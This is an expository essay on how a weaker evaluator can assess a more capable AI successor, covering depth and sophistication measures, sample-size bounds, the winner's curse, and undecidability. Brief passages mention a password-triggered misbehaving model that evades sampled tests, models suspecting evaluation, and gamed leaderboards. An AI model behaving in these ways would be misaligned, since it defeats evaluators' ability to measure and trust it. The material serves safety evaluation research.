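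Doty and Moser's first version of depth uses finite-state transducers, machines that read and write bits and whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states they are in. A sequence is finite-state deep if, for transducers of any given size, sufficiently larger ones can produce infinitely many long stretches of the sequence from inputs that are shorter by at least some fixed fraction of the stretch's length. Doty and Moser construct such a sequence in stages, each time choosing a block that small transducers can't compress and repeating it until the copies are twelve times as long as everything before. A transducer large enough to store the block can print a whole copy for each bit it reads, while a small one needs the block spelled out in its input every time. The sequence is deep because of the memory its pattern requires, rather than the time.

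Their second version concerns endless lists of yes-or-no questions. A predictor assigns a probability to each answer without seeing the earlier answers, and it must run in polynomial time, meaning at most a fixed power of the question's position in the list. The list is deep if, for every such predictor, another one with more time does better by a factor that has no upper limit as the list continues. A list is shallow if some predictor always gets it right, because more time can't improve on that, or if it looks random to all of these predictors.

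The best example is a bounded halting problem, which asks whether a given machine accepts a given input within a stated time limit. Doty and Moser prove that the list of answers is deep in their sense, although it is shallow in Bennett's, like every list that a program can compute. So in the bounded version of depth, an object can be deep merely because it takes a lot of computation to produce. This is closer to the position of a real evaluator facing a stronger system.

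Both versions have their own slow growth laws, but these cover only suitably weak processes. For instance, a transducer that preserves all the information in its input can't create finite-state depth. *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings* (2010) proves a similar law for polynomial-time compressors, but also has to weaken the permitted processes to match.

### Sophistication

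The second measure divides a description into structure and detail. In talks in 1973 and 1974, Kolmogorov proposed describing a string x in two parts. The first part describes a finite set S that contains x, and the second gives the position of x in a list of the members of S. The set is a model of the string. (Statisticians also use two-part codes to score competing models.)

Suppose x is a million bits long, with 100,000 ones in random positions. A good model of x is the set of all million-bit strings with exactly 100,000 ones. Describing this set takes only a few dozen bits beyond a fixed program, because the program needs only the length and the number of ones. Identifying x within the set takes about 469,000 more bits. The number of ones is the structure in x, and the 469,000 bits are detail about where those ones fall.

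Kolmogorov's structure function records the best model of each size:

h_x(i) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ i }

As i grows, the model can say more about x, so the set gets smaller. The total length i + h_x(i) can't fall much below K(x), because the two parts together are a description of x. The smallest i at which the total comes close to K(x) is the length of the structure, and beyond that point a longer model only describes random detail. Moshe Koppel named this length the sophistication of x in the 1980s, using functions as models rather than sets. Antunes and Fortnow later simplified his definition for finite strings, as did Li and Vitányi independently:

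soph_c(x) = min { |p| : U(p, d) = x for some d, p halts on every input, and |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c }

Here p is the model and d is the rest of the data. The program p must halt on every input. Otherwise, p could be a short interpreter and d the shortest program for x, and no string would have more than a few hundred bits of structure.

A string of zeros and a string of coin flips both have very low sophistication. The zeros need no detail beyond the model, and the best model for the coin flips is the set of all strings of that length. The halting table has a sophistication of nearly n bits, almost all of its complexity. Kolmogorov asked whether some strings fit no simple model, and later work showed that such strings exist. According to Antunes and colleagues, researchers believe these strings are unlikely to appear in a statistical experiment.

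Nobody can prove that a specific string has high sophistication. Finzi and colleagues derive this from Chaitin's theorem, which limits how much complexity a formal system can prove any specific string to have. A string's sophistication can't be much greater than its complexity, so proving high sophistication would also prove high complexity. For ordinary formal systems and machines, the limit is typically a few thousand bits, whereas the largest AI models hold terabytes.

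### How depth and sophistication are related

One of these measures counts steps and the other counts bits, but Antunes and colleagues proved that they are nearly the same measure on different scales. To convert steps to bits, let bb(t) be the length of the shortest program that halts after at least t steps. This is the inverse of the busy beaver function, and it grows extremely slowly. Write depth^bb_c(x) for bb(depth_c(x)). Then for some constant e, and all x above a certain length,

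depth^bb_{c + e log|x|}(x) ≤ soph_c(x) + e log|x|

soph_{c + e log|x|}(x) ≤ depth^bb_c(x) + e log|x|

For the first inequality, take a model p of s bits that halts on every input. A program can run p on every possible d of the right length and record the longest running time. That program is only slightly longer than s bits, and it takes longer to run than computing x from its two-part description. So the depth of x can't be much greater than the longest time a program of about s bits can run before halting.

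The second starts from a near-shortest program of k bits that outputs x and a program of l bits that runs at least as long before it halts. We can list the outputs of all k-bit programs in the order in which they finish and insert a marker whenever an l-bit program halts. There are at most 2^l markers, so about l bits are enough to specify which stretch between markers contains x. That stretch is the model, and the position of x within it is the data. Locating x in a long stretch takes more bits, but identifying the stretch takes fewer because the list has room for only a few that long, so the total stays close to k.

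So an object has a lot of structure, in this sense, exactly when it takes enormously long to compute from a short description. The logarithmic terms are necessary, because Antunes and colleagues show that some strings have rescaled depth close to their full length at some fixed significance level while their sophistication stays below a fixed bound.

### How stable the measures are

Sophistication depends on how much longer than the shortest description a two-part description may be. Antunes and colleagues prove that this choice can matter enormously. For every large enough c, there are infinitely many strings x with

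soph_c(x) − soph_{c + e log c}(x) ≥ ¾|x|

where e is again a constant. Allowing a few more bits in the description can therefore remove an amount of structure equal to three quarters of the string's length. If the extra allowance is a multiple of log|x|, the sophistication of some strings drops from almost their full length to almost nothing.

Sophistication can rank the same two designs in opposite orders under two reasonable settings for how much extra description length to allow. Antunes and Fortnow tried to avoid this with coarse sophistication, which adds the extra length to the score as a penalty. But the result may then change just as sharply with the weight of the penalty. It is safer to treat sophistication as a curve, with one value for each setting.

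Depth and sophistication also depend on what information the observer already has. In *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, Bédard (2020) gives the universal machine an extra string z to consult and finds that the two measures can then differ. If z is the first 1,000 bits of the halting probability Ω, for example, a 200-bit program that reads z can run for about as long as a 1,200-bit program without it. With z available, an object may therefore need a model of only 200 bits, while its running time still corresponds to 1,200 bits on the ordinary busy beaver scale.

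The gap depends on which facts z contains about halting and how easily a program can use them. Bits 501 to 2,000 of Ω, for example, don't help with any halting problem until a program also has the first 500, and then they all become useful at once. So even the amount of structure in a successor's design depends on both the design and what the evaluator knows.

Bédard shows that the rescaled depth of a pair of objects is roughly the larger of the first object's depth and the second object's depth given the first. So when a deep system quickly builds a successor, the pair is little deeper than the system alone.

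### Why feasible systems all look alike

These measures have a more serious drawback for comparing real evaluators with real successors. The following is an inference from their definitions, and the second inequality of Antunes and colleagues leads to the same result.

Suppose a near-shortest program of k bits computes a design x within 2^|x| steps. Let S be the set of all strings that k-bit programs output within that time. Describing S requires only k and the length of x, which take a small multiple of log|x| bits to state. S has at most 2^k strings, so k more bits are enough to pick out x. Together, these two parts are barely longer than the shortest description of x, so S is a valid model and the sophistication of x is only O(log|x|). For a design of a trillion bits, k and the length of x take about 40 bits each, so the description of S, including the fixed part of the program, is probably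 a few hundred bits long.

Nearly every design that anyone could build should satisfy the condition. Lloyd estimates that the universe has performed fewer than 2^400 operations in its history. If a computer with random bits could simulate that history in a comparable number of steps, the slow growth law makes it very unlikely that any design x of more than 400 bits has a depth above the limit of 2^|x|. Any other limit that a short program can compute from |x|, even a tower of exponents, gives the same result.

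On this measure, a thermostat's program and the most capable AI system that anyone could build would each have at most a few hundred bits of structure. The model S correctly describes the AI system as a typical output of programs of a certain length, but nobody could list the members of S or use it to predict anything. Finzi and colleagues also point out that strings with high sophistication take longer to compute from their best description than any computable function of that sophistication. A measure that counts only structure that takes this long to compute will miss everything that a real system could learn or build. To tell feasible systems apart, a measure has to limit the observer's computing time.

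### Epiplexity

The obvious remedy is to put a time limit into the definition of sophistication, but Finzi and colleagues show that this makes the sophistication of every string trivial. They propose a measure called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It applies to a random variable X, in practice a large data set, rather than to a single string. The models are programs P that can calculate the probability of any possible data set, and generate samples, within T steps. The best model is the one that gives the shortest two-part code on average:

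P* = the program P that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*. The other term, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), which measures how much of X still looks random to an observer limited to time T.

A cryptographic random number generator shows how epiplexity differs from earlier measures. It stretches a short seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips. The output has low Kolmogorov complexity because the seed and the generator are short. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a polynomial-time observer the output has nearly maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity, so it counts as noise, as an encrypted file does to anyone without the key.

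Much less has been proved about data with high epiplexity. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then some data has epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of its length. This guarantees only very slow growth, and the evidence for larger amounts comes from experiments.

Searching through all programs is impossible, so the experiments use neural networks and estimate how much information each one has absorbed in training. The quick method adds up the gap between the network's prediction error and its final error over the course of training. A more rigorous method trains a second network on samples from the first and counts the bits needed to guide it. The quick estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank data sets in a similar order. Both depend on the quality of the training, so the rankings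 are more informative than the exact values.

One experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that turn on or off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The three rules tested were about equally short, so they had almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, but the models learned very different amounts from them. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, so the data was all entropy. With rule 54, they kept improving as training continued, and the epiplexity was high.

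A further experiment with rule 54 is more relevant to weak evaluators. A network with little computing power can't apply the rule repeatedly, so it has to learn about the patterns that emerge, such as small shapes that travel along the row and collide. Its epiplexity rose as it got more computing power. Above a certain threshold, a network that worked through the intermediate steps became the better model, probably because it had learned to apply the simple rule itself. The epiplexity then fell abruptly, so the observer with less computing power needed the longer model. Likewise, an evaluator too weak to run its successor step by step may need a more complex theory of what the successor will do than a stronger one would.

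Predicting data can also take more structure than producing it. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery, in which a reader who can predict the killer's name must have worked out who did it, while the author could have chosen the killer first. To test this, they hid some of the starting cells of rule 30 and had models predict the row four steps later. The computing power needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, which suggests that the models were trying every possibility. In an easier version with random sequences, the models learned to infer the hidden information from the data, which the program generating the data couldn't do.

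The order of the data also matters. In chess records, a model given the moves first can easily compute the final board, while a model given the final board first has to infer the moves that led to it. Putting the board first gave higher epiplexity, and models trained that way were about as good at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. English text had more epiplexity than chess games, and small images had the least, with over 99 percent of their information looking random. This fits the observation that training on text helps with a wider range of tasks, though Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

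An evaluator's natural data set is a record of how a successor behaves on many inputs. The epiplexity of that record would measure how much the evaluator could learn about the successor in the time available. Access to the successor's code might reduce that amount sharply. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that teaches a risk model about financial crises. The model has to learn the simulator's rules from its output, but with the source code, it may have almost nothing left to learn. The code helps only an observer with enough time to run it. The weak networks in the rule 54 experiment would have gained little from a copy of the rule, because they didn't have enough computing time to apply it 48 times.

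## How much evidence does it take to prefer a more complex design?

An evaluator too weak to follow its successor's code can still check the successor's results. If the successor forecasts tomorrow's rainfall, for example, the evaluator needs only a rain gauge and a way to keep score. A few lines of code can keep score for a design of any length, so the evaluator is limited here by the amount of data, not by its own size. It needs enough results to tell a better design from a lucky one, and far more if someone used the same results to choose the design.

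### Paying for extra length

A long enough model can fit any record by memorizing it. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the standard example of fitting a curve to n points. Some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through all of them, but it follows the noise in the data and usually predicts new points badly. The minimum description length (MDL) rule, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, guards against this by charging each model for its own length. Given data D, the rule is to choose the model H that minimizes

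L(H) + L(D|H)

Here L(H) is the length of the model in bits, and L(D|H) is the length of the data when encoded using the model. If the model assigns probabilities, L(D|H) is −log₂ P(D|H), so an event with a probability of 50 percent under the model takes one bit to encode, and a one-in-a-thousand event takes about ten. The definition of sophistication uses a similar sum, but MDL in practice replaces shortest programs with ordinary codes, whose lengths a program can compute. According to *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, minimizing the sum is equivalent to choosing the most probable model, provided that each extra bit of length halves a model's probability before any data arrive.

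Suppose that a successor's weather model is a million bits longer than the old one and saves 0.01 bit per observation. On average it gives about 0.7 percent more probability to what actually happens, such as 50.35 percent instead of 50. After a million observations it has saved only 10,000 bits, and the rule still favours the old model. The extra length pays for itself after

1,000,000 / 0.01 = 100,000,000 observations

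If the new model saved a whole bit each time, a million observations would be enough.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, did this accounting for real language models. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 percent of its size, while gzip compressed it to 32.3 percent. But Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so with the model included, the compressed version was 140 times as large as the original. If the same rates held for more text, Chinchilla would overtake gzip after about 580 gigabytes. Delétang and colleagues also trained smaller models and found that the best model size grew with the amount of data.

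MDL therefore doesn't assume that the world is simple. Grünwald calls it a strategy for learning from limited data. If the true curve is exponential, the rule selects polynomials of increasing degree as more points arrive. A more serious objection is that L(H) depends on how one encodes the model. Storing Chinchilla's parameters at half the precision would halve L(H). If the predictions stayed as good, Chinchilla's total description length would fall below gzip's with half as much text.

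*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative called prequential coding, which avoids this problem. A sender and a receiver start with the same untrained model and the same training procedure. The model predicts the next batch of data, the sender transmits the information needed to correct the model's errors, and then both sides train their copies on that batch. The receiver ends up with the trained model without being sent any parameters. Since every prediction is about data the model has not yet seen, memorizing earlier data helps only if it improves later predictions, and no separate penalty for length is needed.

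### Testing on fresh cases

An evaluator can get the same protection by waiting until the design is final and then testing it on fresh cases, drawn at random from the kind it will meet in use. Let p be the design's true error rate and p̂ its error rate in m independent tests. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how often the two differ by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

To know the error rate within 0.01 with 99.9 percent confidence, set ε to 0.01 and the right side to 0.001. Solving for m gives

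m = ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 38,000

The formula does not include the design's length, so a thermostat's program and a trillion-bit successor both need 38,000 tests. Raising the confidence to 99.9999 percent increases that number only to about 73,000. Making the estimate ten times as precise requires a hundred times as many tests.

### Choosing among many designs

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a design that someone fixed before the tests. If the evaluator instead tries a million candidates on the same cases and keeps the best, some of them will have been lucky. The probability that at least one of the million estimates is off by 0.01 or more is at most a million times the probability for a single one. To keep the total at 0.001, the evaluator has to divide it by a million:

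m = ln(2 × 1,000,000/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 107,000

Evaluating a million candidates therefore takes less than three times as many tests as evaluating one. The guarantee holds for all of them at once, so it also holds for the one the evaluator picks, however it makes the choice.

Each doubling of the number of candidates adds about 3,500 tests, so every bit of choice costs 3,500 tests. A million candidates amount to 20 bits. But an optimizer that can adjust every bit of a design in response to the test results has as many bits of choice as the design has. The Occam bound covers this case. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give a general form of it. For a design of L bits, with probability at least 1 − δ,

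true error − measured error ≤ √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

The proof divides the permitted failure probability δ among all possible designs as Levin's search divides its time, so each design of L bits gets δ × 2^(−L).

For a million-bit design and a margin of 0.01, the formula gives about 3.5 billion cases. The same design would need only 38,000 if it had been final before anyone drew the test cases, because a design's length affects the number needed only when the design could have adapted to the data used to judge it. The larger number is always sufficient but often unnecessary, since many designs fitted to far fewer cases do well on new ones.

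Language models have long descriptions and are fitted to their training data. Finzi and colleagues note that today's models have hundreds of times as many parameters as training documents. If each document counts as one case, the bound is useful only after compression severe enough to cripple the model. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) instead counts each token, a word or piece of a word, as a case. With a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens, this gives meaningful bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters. Finzi and colleagues show that when training data grow in proportion to the model, at about 20 tokens per parameter, the bounds become tighter as models get larger. This is a counterexample to the idea that more complex systems are always harder to vouch for, although the bounds cover only how well a model predicts text like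 its training text.

### What selection does to a noisy score

Suppose a million designs are equally good and each score has a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ. The best score will then be too high by about 4.9σ on average, since 4.9 is roughly the expected maximum of a million standard normal draws. For example, if a million designs guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, σ is 1.6 percentage points and the best design will get nearly 58 percent right. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) derives the general formula and connects it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize.

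When the designs differ in quality, selection still finds good ones, but they look better than they are. If quality varies as much as the random error does, the best-looking of a million designs will appear to beat the average by about 6.9 times the error's standard deviation, and half of that lead will be real.

The remedy is to test the winner again on cases that played no part in choosing it. An evaluator can screen a million designs with a crude test and then test only the winner on 38,000 fresh cases. If it then uses those results to pick a different design, the cases are no longer fresh. When there are no fresh cases, statistical corrections such as the one in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) can still give a valid estimate for the winner.

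*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small test set. With 16 test items, the final score exceeded the accuracy on 600 unused items by 13 to 20 percentage points; with 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In some loops that started from a good instruction, the test score rose by 12.5 points although real accuracy fell by 2.2. Most rewrites after the first were harmful, as Mahoney had expected of random changes to a program. But loops with only 16 items gained about 14 points on a task of sorting questions by type, so even a very noisy test can produce real improvement. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

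Selection is harder to correct for when the evaluator doesn't know it happened. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies could privately test many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and publish only the best one. In its simulations, a company with weaker models could overtake a stronger rival that submitted only once.

### Rare failures

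Measuring an error rate to within 0.01 is not precise enough for a design that must fail less than once in a million tests. If a design fails with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5 percent when n exceeds about 3/p. An evaluator therefore needs about 3 million tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. To allow for one failure, it needs about 4.7 million.

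*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets for language models typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. At one failure in a million, a billion queries would produce about a thousand failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the sizes of eight sets of safety tests with the sizes such calculations require. The test sets were large enough for common harms but about a thousand times too small for rare ones.

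Better-chosen tests can reduce the number needed. Kaur imagines a skilled attack that would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of safe ones. If a model resists the attack once, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Ordinary test prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence, if an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on one in 2,000. But the evaluator must know roughly how often the attack succeeds against each kind of model, which is difficult for a successor unlike any earlier model.

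Proof can also replace some of the tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines the two by proving that a program is correct on part of its inputs and sampling only from the rest. If a proof covers 99 percent of expected use, 30,000 clean tests on the remaining 1 percent provide the same assurance as 3 million across all expected use.

Jones and colleagues instead use the most dangerous queries in a small sample to predict the worst in a much larger one. They measure how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, even if it has not done so yet. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the pattern continues beyond the sample. A successor that misbehaves only when given a particular password would break that assumption, because the sample would contain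 no sign of the failure.

Developers also have to decide when to stop testing. If they check the results every day and stop as soon as the numbers look good, the usual confidence levels no longer hold. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The bound remains valid no matter when developers stop.

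### Errors that more tests do not remove

These calculations assume that the evaluator scores each answer correctly. Suppose that a successor gets 5 percent of its answers wrong, but the evaluator marks two in five of those wrong answers as correct. The measured error rate will approach 3 percent. After 38,000 tests, the evaluator may be 99.9 percent confident that the true rate is between 2 and 4 percent, even though it is 5 percent. More tests reduce random error but not a systematic error like this one.

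More judges help only if they make different mistakes. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. The panel's random error falls to less than a third of one judge's, so its scores become much more consistent but hardly less biased.

The scores may not reveal the bias. Many language models used as judges are biased toward longer, more elaborate answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that no number of comparisons can separate this bias from real quality, because both affect the verdicts in the same way. The evaluator needs either some trusted labels or a test that presents the same content in two styles and checks whether the verdict changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a correction that works for one model may fail for another. A correction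 based on an old system's mistakes may therefore fail for a successor that makes different ones.

Selection makes systematic errors worse because the search favours designs that the evaluator overrates, and retesting with the same evaluator will repeat the mistake. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example with no random error, in which a model of the wrong shape is used to choose a treatment. The model predicts that the chosen treatment will produce about the best possible outcome, but the treatment achieves nothing. Testing the model on held-out data doesn't expose the error, because the model is accurate on cases like those in the data and fails on the unusual case that the optimizer picks.

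The tests must also resemble the design's actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers took real conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they used about 1.3 million conversations and four models, and fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at any data from its release. The simulation predicted rates of misbehaviour better than the other methods they tried. Models in the simulation also showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in real use. The paper contrasts this with traditional evaluations.

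The method simulates only one reply at a time, so it can miss how users and the new model adapt to each other over a longer conversation. People would also probably give a much more capable successor tasks they never gave the old model, and no sample of old conversations would include those tasks.

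## Does undecidability rule out checking a stronger program?

A proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs someone tried, so a proof seems a better way to judge a successor that will face unforeseen tasks. But a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no program can correctly judge what every other program will do. Several papers on AI safety conclude from this that nobody can verify a highly capable AI system.

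### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem applies to properties of what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem covers whether a program ever outputs a command to delete a file, for example, but not whether it is shorter than a thousand lines, because a long program and a short one can behave identically.

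The proof shows that such a procedure would solve the halting problem. Suppose an evaluator could always tell whether a program will ever output a command to delete a file. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, write a new program that does the following:

1. Run M on w without outputting anything.
2. If M halts, output a command to delete a file.

The new program outputs the command exactly when M halts on w, so we could use the evaluator's verdict to decide whether M halts on w. For any other property, if a program that never outputs anything has the property, step 2 copies a program that lacks it, and vice versa.

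But the theorem rules out only a single procedure that judges every program correctly. For any particular program, either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" gives the right verdict. The evaluator still has to find out which, but for many programs that is easy. A sound evaluator can also leave the hard cases undecided, or reject them.

### Tiny programs that are hard to judge

The busy beaver results show that even very small programs can be hard to judge, so difficulty does not always increase with size. The proof of the fifth busy beaver value, completed in 2024, dealt with machines that each take only 44 bits to specify. One of them, known as Skelet #17, never halts, and Blanchard and colleagues report that the proof of this takes almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

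A six-state machine takes about 56 bits to specify, the same as seven characters of text. One of them, called Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly applies the rule

H(x) = 3x/2 if x is even, (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd

which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers so far ever become more than twice as numerous as the even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, this becomes less and less likely as the sequence continues. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that Antihydra ever halts at less than one in 10^224,000,000. But nobody has proved that it runs forever, and the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which is notoriously hard. (The Collatz rule halves even numbers and triples odd ones and adds one, and the conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.)

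The sixth busy beaver value is still unknown. bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a page kept by the online collaboration that found the fifth, listed 608 unsolved machines on 30 October 2026, down from 964 on 8 September, counting equivalent machines as one. AI systems have helped to settle many of the recent cases, but Antihydra is still on the list of hard ones. Blanchard and colleagues predicted, partly as a joke, that nobody will ever prove the sixth value. Radó had called the fourth "entirely hopeless at present", but Brady later proved it. Brady also made the failed prediction about the fifth.

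Slightly larger machines can encode famous conjectures. A 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. A 744-state machine, which takes about 17,000 bits to specify, halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the AI model Claude, so we now know this machine runs forever. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the proof consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, another proof assistant, or about a thousand lines for every bit of the machine.

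The usual axioms of mathematics are not enough to determine whether some small programs halt. theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a 230-state machine, specified in only about 4,500 bits, that halts if and only if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, leads to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that ZFC can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. So if the machine runs forever, an evaluator that relied only on proofs in ZFC couldn't establish that it does, however large the evaluator was.

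### Larger programs that people have verified

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the seL4 kernel behaves as its specification requires. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the memory and hardware that all other programs use. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C, making it tens of thousands of times as long as Antihydra. The proof covers every input and implies, for instance, that the C code never crashes.

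The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 for every line of C. It took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel took about two. The proof was feasible because the team designed the kernel with it in mind, avoiding features of C that are hard to reason about and first writing a prototype in a cleaner language. Nobody has done the same for the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines and was not designed to be verified.

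The person who relies on a program doesn't have to do this work. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee proposed in the 1990s, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys a stated safety policy. The recipient runs a small checker and refuses the program if the proof is missing or wrong. This arrangement suits a weak evaluator and a strong supplier, because finding the proof may take great ability that checking it doesn't require. The Riemann proof is an extreme example. Attempts to write it as readable text ran to over 250,000 pages, but Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the code had passed several independent checks within a day of its release.

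### The case that alignment is unverifiable

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify the safety of a general AI system "infallibly, completely, and tractably". If the system may receive unlimited inputs, Rice's theorem applies, and by Gödel's theorem some true claims about safety have no proof in a given formal system. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that considering only finite hardware doesn't help, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. One can describe a halting computation as a finite grid of times and memory cells, so a complete list would reveal which programs never halt.

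This rules out a perfect evaluator for all systems, but an incomplete evaluator can still be useful. The proof checker in proof-carrying code is sound and fast, though it rejects safe programs that come without a proof. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also concerns a procedure for all statements, so it doesn't prevent a proof about one particular program. A proof that a sorting program works may make no assumptions about the size of the computer's memory, and it then covers hardware of every size.

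Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but stress that it concerns an "arbitrary" AI system. Developers could instead start from components with proven properties and combine them in ways that preserve those properties, which would let them build an unlimited number of different verified systems.

Melo and colleagues emphasize systems that are guaranteed to halt. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size. If the input has L bits, an evaluator can in principle try all 2^L inputs and check every output. The question is therefore decidable, but checking every input is rarely practical. A 28-by-28 black-and-white image has 784 bits, so there are about 10^236 possible images.

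Fixing the input size matters as much as requiring the program to halt. For example, a program could take an even number, try every way to write it as the sum of two primes, and output "yes" if it finds one and "no" if it doesn't. It halts on every input, but proving that it never outputs "no" for an even number above 2 means proving Goldbach's conjecture.

An evaluator needs roughly twice the memory of a finite computer with no input to check whether that computer will ever stop. If the computer has M bits of memory, it has at most 2^M states, so if it is still running after 2^M steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. The evaluator can simulate it and count the steps with about M bits more. Melo and colleagues also suggest that checking a finite computer takes a much bigger one, which would need a still bigger one to check it. Their claim is close to the old argument about complexity,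 and it is wrong for memory. The evaluator is far more likely to run out of time.

Melo and colleagues' most practical proposal is to check outputs instead of the network. A judge function examines each output before release, and if it rejects one, the system returns a default answer that the judge is known to accept. Every answer then satisfies the judge, however large or poorly understood the network is. The default answers may make the system less useful, and the guarantee covers only one answer at a time. An agent runs its network in a loop, and many acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result. They would force such loops to end after a limited number of steps, which limits the problem but doesn't show that the sequence is safe.

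### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita replies that a certificate for one finite system is of little use if the system then changes itself. The paper represents self-modification as a rule that computes the code of a program's next version from its current code. Some programs stay safe or stay unsafe after the change, and others switch. For the rules the paper's theorem covers, whether a program switches depends only on what it computes, so Rice's theorem applies again, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will switch.

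The paper concludes that no algorithm can determine whether the next version of a system known to be safe will also be safe. This doesn't follow, because the hard cases in the proof include programs whose current safety is unknown. In the paper's own example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the modification removes every answer except the one for input 0. If the current version is safe, the next one must be unsafe, so predicting the outcome is trivial.

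Undecidability does support a weaker claim, which is that knowing a system's current answer is safe isn't always enough to determine whether its answer will be safe after a modification. Suppose a modification makes a system answer question A the way it used to answer question B. Even if the old answer to A is known to be safe, the new answer to A depends on the old answer to B, and no algorithm can determine that answer for every program. But the evaluator can compute the new version's code and examine it before anyone runs it, so it doesn't have to predict the change from the old version alone.

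Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and therefore that only narrow AI can be certified permanently safe. A counterexample is a system whose nth version outputs the number n. It never stops changing, yet a short proof by induction shows that no version will output a negative number. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that limiting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement.

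*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) shows how such limits might work. Programming languages that let a program rewrite its own interpreter have existed since the 1980s, and they are very hard to reason about. Mitchell Wand proved that in one such setting, two pieces of code are safely interchangeable only if they are identical apart from their variable names. Amin proposes a gate, a small trusted checker that accepts a modification only with a proof that the modification satisfies a policy. The proposer can be a person, a search program or a language model, and doesn't need to be trusted.

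In Amin's example, the policy requires every change to be a conservative extension, which can add behaviour but must preserve what already exists. One proposal lets a number be used as a function, so that (2 3 4) multiplies the three numbers and yields 24. The gate admits it with a proof checked in Lean, and (+ 1 2) still yields 3. Another proposal would double every numerical result. No proof exists that this preserves the old behaviour, so the gate refuses it.

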